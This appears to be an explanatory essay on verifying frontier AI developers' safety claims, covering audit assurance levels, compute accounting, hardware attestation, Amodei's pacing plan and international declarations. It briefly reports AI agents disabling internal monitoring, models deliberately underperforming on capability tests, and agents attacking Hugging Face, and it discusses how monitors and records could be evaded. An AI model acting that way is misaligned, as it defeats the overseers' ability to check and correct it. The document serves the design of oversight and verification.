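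The levels exist because an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about what they examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot has strong safeguards but never see an internal research model with fewer safeguards and more permissions. The company might also loosen a filter the week after the audit, or protect its product well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal.

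At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch carelessness, but still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. An AAL-4 audit should work even against a company with a lot of money and a strong motive to cheat, though no audit can rule out a completely new trick.

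Independence rules also become stricter. AAL-2 auditors need cooling-off periods and income from more than one source. At AAL-3, the company being audited can't pay the auditor, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to have at least an AAL-1 audit, and the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that when a model scores above 60% on a set of hacking tasks, the company uses it internally only if an automated monitor checks everything the model does. The 60% figure is invented.

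**AAL-1.** The auditor spends three weeks testing the company's main internal model, which scores 72% and therefore needs the monitor. The company demonstrates the monitor and attests that it is always on. The auditor can confirm that the monitor exists and catches most test attacks. They might also notice an obvious gap, such as a written policy that covers only models for customers. They have to take the company's word that the monitor runs everywhere and that no other model scores above 60%.

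**AAL-2.** Over several months, the auditor repeats some of the company's hacking tests and looks for signs that a model deliberately underperformed to stay below 60%. The auditor also asks engineers whether anyone switches off the monitor when it slows down their work. The company provides a list of 400 internal projects that use models above the threshold, and the auditor checks the logs of 40 chosen at random. If the monitor was off in half of the projects, the auditor will almost certainly find out, but if it was off in only four, the sample has about a one in three chance of including any of them. The sample also can't include projects that the company left off the list.

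At **AAL-3**, the auditor no longer needs the list, because they can see internal deployments as they happen and examine any system. If a team starts a model without the monitor, the auditor's own software should raise an alert. The auditor also accounts for the company's computing power to look for large undisclosed models. All of this assumes that the records are accurate, which is already doubtful because OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. The auditor therefore has to consider tampering by models as well as staff.

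At **AAL-4**, the auditor assumes that the company may have falsified its records. Several teams work independently, visit data centres at short notice, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. The chips provide evidence of what they are running, so a false log entry is no longer enough to hide an unmonitored model.

### Compute accounting and hardware attestation

Compute accounting means tracking how a company uses its chips to see whether it has enough unexplained computing power for a secret training run. The auditor estimates how much computing the chips could have done and subtracts the work the company can document.

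Suppose the company has 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In 90 days, they can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The company documents 2.9 × 10²⁶, leaving 0.2 × 10²⁶ unexplained. If a model needs at least 10²⁶ operations of training to pass the hacking threshold, the unexplained operations are at most a fifth of what a secret model would require.

But over five such quarters, the gaps would add up to enough computation to train a secret model, so the auditor has to keep a running total. The precision needed also depends on the company's size. With a million chips, the same percentage gap would be 2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train two secret models. The auditor must also look for chips that the company rents elsewhere.

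Compute accounting works less well when the company can break its promise with little computing. Running a model usually takes far less computing than training it, so a team could use an existing model without the monitor and hardly affect the totals. Someone could also take a model just below the threshold and push it over with a little extra training. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-3 to detect major undisclosed training runs, but they expect only AAL-4 to detect fairly small ones and hidden systems without safeguards.

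Hardware attestation can help with these smaller violations. A secure part of the chip holds a key that the owner can't read. When a program starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with the key. The auditor can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved model and monitor. A changed program produces a different fingerprint, so the auditor learns whether the approved version is running without seeing the weights or relying on the company's word.

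A company might respond by tampering with the chips, so AAL-4 includes taking some apart. If 1% of the 100,000 chips were compromised, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% (100 chips) were compromised, the chance would fall to 26%, and those chips could still be enough to run a model without its monitor.

This technology is at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute ran evaluations that protected both sides' secrets by using secure areas of Nvidia chips. These tests involved only small systems that were not in regular use.

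### How far practice had got by late 2026

Brundage and colleagues consider METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report one of the first AAL-1 audits. The other placements in the table are estimates based on their criteria.

| Engagement | Closest level | What kept it from going higher |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, 2025 | AAL-1 | One staff interview and mostly written answers |
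| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | AAL-1 | One system, and little on how the company works |
| The Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | AAL-1, with deeper evidence about one incident | Six days, and no assessment of safeguards |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | OpenAI selects the material and the staff |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | AAL-2 | Some excluded material, and no known right to examine everything |

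AVERI published its forecast in January 2026 and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. METR's access at Anthropic began about three months after that. The forecast was good, especially since "ready" referred to the methods and the protection of secrets, and much of the later negotiation was about who could publish what. METR has the access needed for an AAL-2 audit but has not yet published a conclusion about Anthropic as a whole. Its reviews in October and November each covered a particular risk.

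AAL-3 in early 2027 looks much less likely. No publicly known agreement gives an auditor white-box access to all of a company's models, several years to work and a full account of its computing power. Accenture's five-year programme with Anthropic would last long enough, but Anthropic pays for it, which AVERI's rules forbid at AAL-3.

### Amodei's three steps

AVERI's plan deals with how much outsiders can know about a company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to use that knowledge to slow the whole industry down. He argues that AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026 because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He also worries about a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. His plan has three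 steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who also report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible.

Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. The idea had support inside the companies before Amodei's essay. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if it became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

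The first step supports the second because rivals can't easily check on each other. Suppose three developers agree that a human must approve every experiment in which AI agents change how a new model is trained. None of them would let a competitor read its training records, but an evaluator inside each company could read them and report only whether the company had kept the agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that embedded evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". He wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time.

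The second step also has a legal problem, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law. This is probably one reason Amodei writes that some forms of coordination will need government support. Alaga and Schuett had already proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers pause together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. A rule of that kind is easier to check than a general promise to slow down, because an evaluator knows what should trigger the pause.

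A speed limit is harder to define. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a specified capability level. That requires measuring capability, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but if companies only delayed releases, the internal models that most worry Amodei could keep improving at full speed.

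In November, Amodei proposed making parts of his plan law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people.

### Why small promises might lead to larger ones

When a company lets outsiders check a small promise, both sides become better prepared to check a larger one. To let someone inspect its test records, the company has to organise the records, set up secure computers and decide which staff can talk to the inspector, and it can reuse all of this later. The inspector learns what normal records look like and gets better at noticing strange ones. If the inspector doesn't leak anything, the company has a reason to allow more access next time.

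Starting with smaller promises can help rivals coordinate because these promises require less confidence in the other side. Suppose a developer gains 1 unit from slowing down if its rival also slows down, but loses 4 units if the rival races ahead. If p is its confidence that the rival will keep the agreement, slowing down is worthwhile when p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 4, which means p must be above 80%. For a smaller promise, such as reporting serious incidents to each other, the possible gain and loss might be equal, so the developer would only need confidence above 50%.

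A developer that is 60% confident in its rival would therefore accept the small promise and refuse the large one. If evaluators confirm for a year that the rival reports its incidents, the developer's confidence might rise to 85%, and it would then agree to slow down. But keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that a company will keep a hard one, so each step needs to test the rival a little more than the last.

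METR's work with Anthropic fits this argument. METR went from a single staff interview in 2025 to six people inside the company a year later, and finding a mistake in Anthropic's account doesn't seem to have damaged the relationship. But the last and largest increase in access came after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators on the same day, although their earlier dealings with evaluators had differed. Alarm probably explains the timing better than accumulated trust. The earlier work helps explain why METR was ready to start.

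Other industries have a similar history. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a drug disaster killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues point out that aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders supported a 1926 law on aircraft certification because they thought people would not trust flying without it. But regulators raised the standards significantly only after serious crashes decades later.

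### What could stop the progression

**Companies can take promises back**, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Embedded evaluators would not have prevented this, because the company changed the promise openly. They could tell the public what the change allowed the company to do, which is useful but much weaker than a promise that still binds. Requiring companies to announce a weaker commitment six months in advance would help, because evaluators could examine the reasons and rivals that relied on the commitment would have time to respond.

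**Some companies may stay out.** Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies accept audits, the responsible ones bear the cost while the public remains exposed to risks from the companies with the weakest safety practices. An accident at a careless company could also damage trust in the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged trust in nuclear power.

Amodei relies partly on competition, in what he calls a "Race to the Top", to bring in other companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people have done this. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that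 Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Competition for recruits might well spread an undemanding practice such as an annual review, but it seems unlikely to make a rival accept a long delay to its best model.

**Joining can put a developer at a disadvantage.** An audit fee of about $1 million is small for a large developer. Delays and the risk of leaks are larger burdens, and slowing down while others don't would be the largest. A developer might therefore accept every level of inspection and still refuse to slow down. The public would then be much better informed, but Amodei's second step would have failed. A law covering all developers in a country would remove much of the disadvantage, at least within that country.

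**AI may improve faster than the institutions for verifying it.** This is the most serious problem for a gradual plan. Amodei's warning of 6 to 12 months, counted from September 2026, covers March to September 2027. AVERI's earliest date for AAL-4 is late 2027. If both estimates were right, the danger would arrive before anyone could verify the claims of a company determined to cheat.

Amodei writes that the steps don't have to happen strictly in order, which makes the plan more realistic. Engineers can work on hardware attestation while evaluators are still learning to sample logs, and governments can start negotiating before every company has an embedded team. But some steps do have to wait for others. If companies or countries agreed to a speed limit before anyone could check compliance, each would have to trust the others or assume they were cheating.

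### The joint statement and the Paris Declaration

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders call on companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

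The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The United States and China were not among them. By October, nearly 30 countries supported the statement, Jefferson Public Radio reported, citing the Finnish foreign ministry. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds.

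Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws now and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. The EU can already fine developers and inspect their models, so governments can enforce the law while they negotiate. But enforcement in Europe and America would not reach a developer in a country that refused to take part, so some agreement between states is also necessary.

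In the next step, nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, joined nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, in signing a declaration in Paris on 9 November. The list of signatories in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not include Google, Meta, xAI, the United States or China. All signatories committed to developing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

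The developers' promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep this promise by continuing what it already does. The promise about shutdowns is easier to test, because an evaluator could ask the company to stop a model during an exercise and measure how long it took.

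### What verification between states would add

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is useful for computing power, because IAEA inspectors check a country's records of nuclear material against what they find on site, much as an auditor would check a developer's logs against its chips. It is less useful for the models themselves, because someone can quickly copy a model's weights and run them elsewhere, while enriched uranium is hard to make and can't be copied.

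Governments checking each other's developers would have to look for undeclared data centres, whereas a company audit starts with a known company. Inspectors could compare the number of advanced chips that factories had made with the number at declared sites, and look for buildings that used unusual amounts of electricity. A domestic auditor can usually expect the government's support, but international inspectors would have to consider that a government might help its own developers cheat, for example by warning them before an inspection or running the forbidden model in a military laboratory.

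This is why Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and suggest that verifying cooperation between the United States and China may require it. Hardware attestation would be particularly valuable, since neither country would want the other's inspectors to study its best models. A signed message from the chip could confirm that an approved model was running, without revealing how the model worked. Both countries would first have to trust the chip, which is difficult if one of them designed it.

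Verification also requires a way to respond to violations. If inspectors found a forbidden training run in Illinois, the state could take the developer to court, but if a foreign government was responsible, other countries could only respond with measures such as sanctions, ending the agreement or resuming their own development. An agreement would need to define violations in advance and set how long a country had to correct them, or a small dispute over missing logs could end it.

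The United States and China have taken a first step by agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The channel resembles a company's attestation, because each country decides what to tell the other. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the two governments to use their AI talks to write shared guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on the technical skills that verification requires. Allies could practise on each other first, for example by letting a foreign team account for every chip in one data centre, where a mistake would do little harm.

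There is some disagreement about whether domestic regulation should come first. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one. The AI Futures Project published an ambitious plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but it now thinks it may be good to start with domestic regulation. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, suggests that mid-sized countries and California could combine their economic influence to get the largest companies to follow the joint statement.

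Domestic rules seem the better place to start, because a government that can't verify what its own developers are doing has little proof to offer another country. But it would be a mistake to delay attestation research or agreement on what to count until those rules are complete. Neither depends on a particular law, and both will take longer than writing one.
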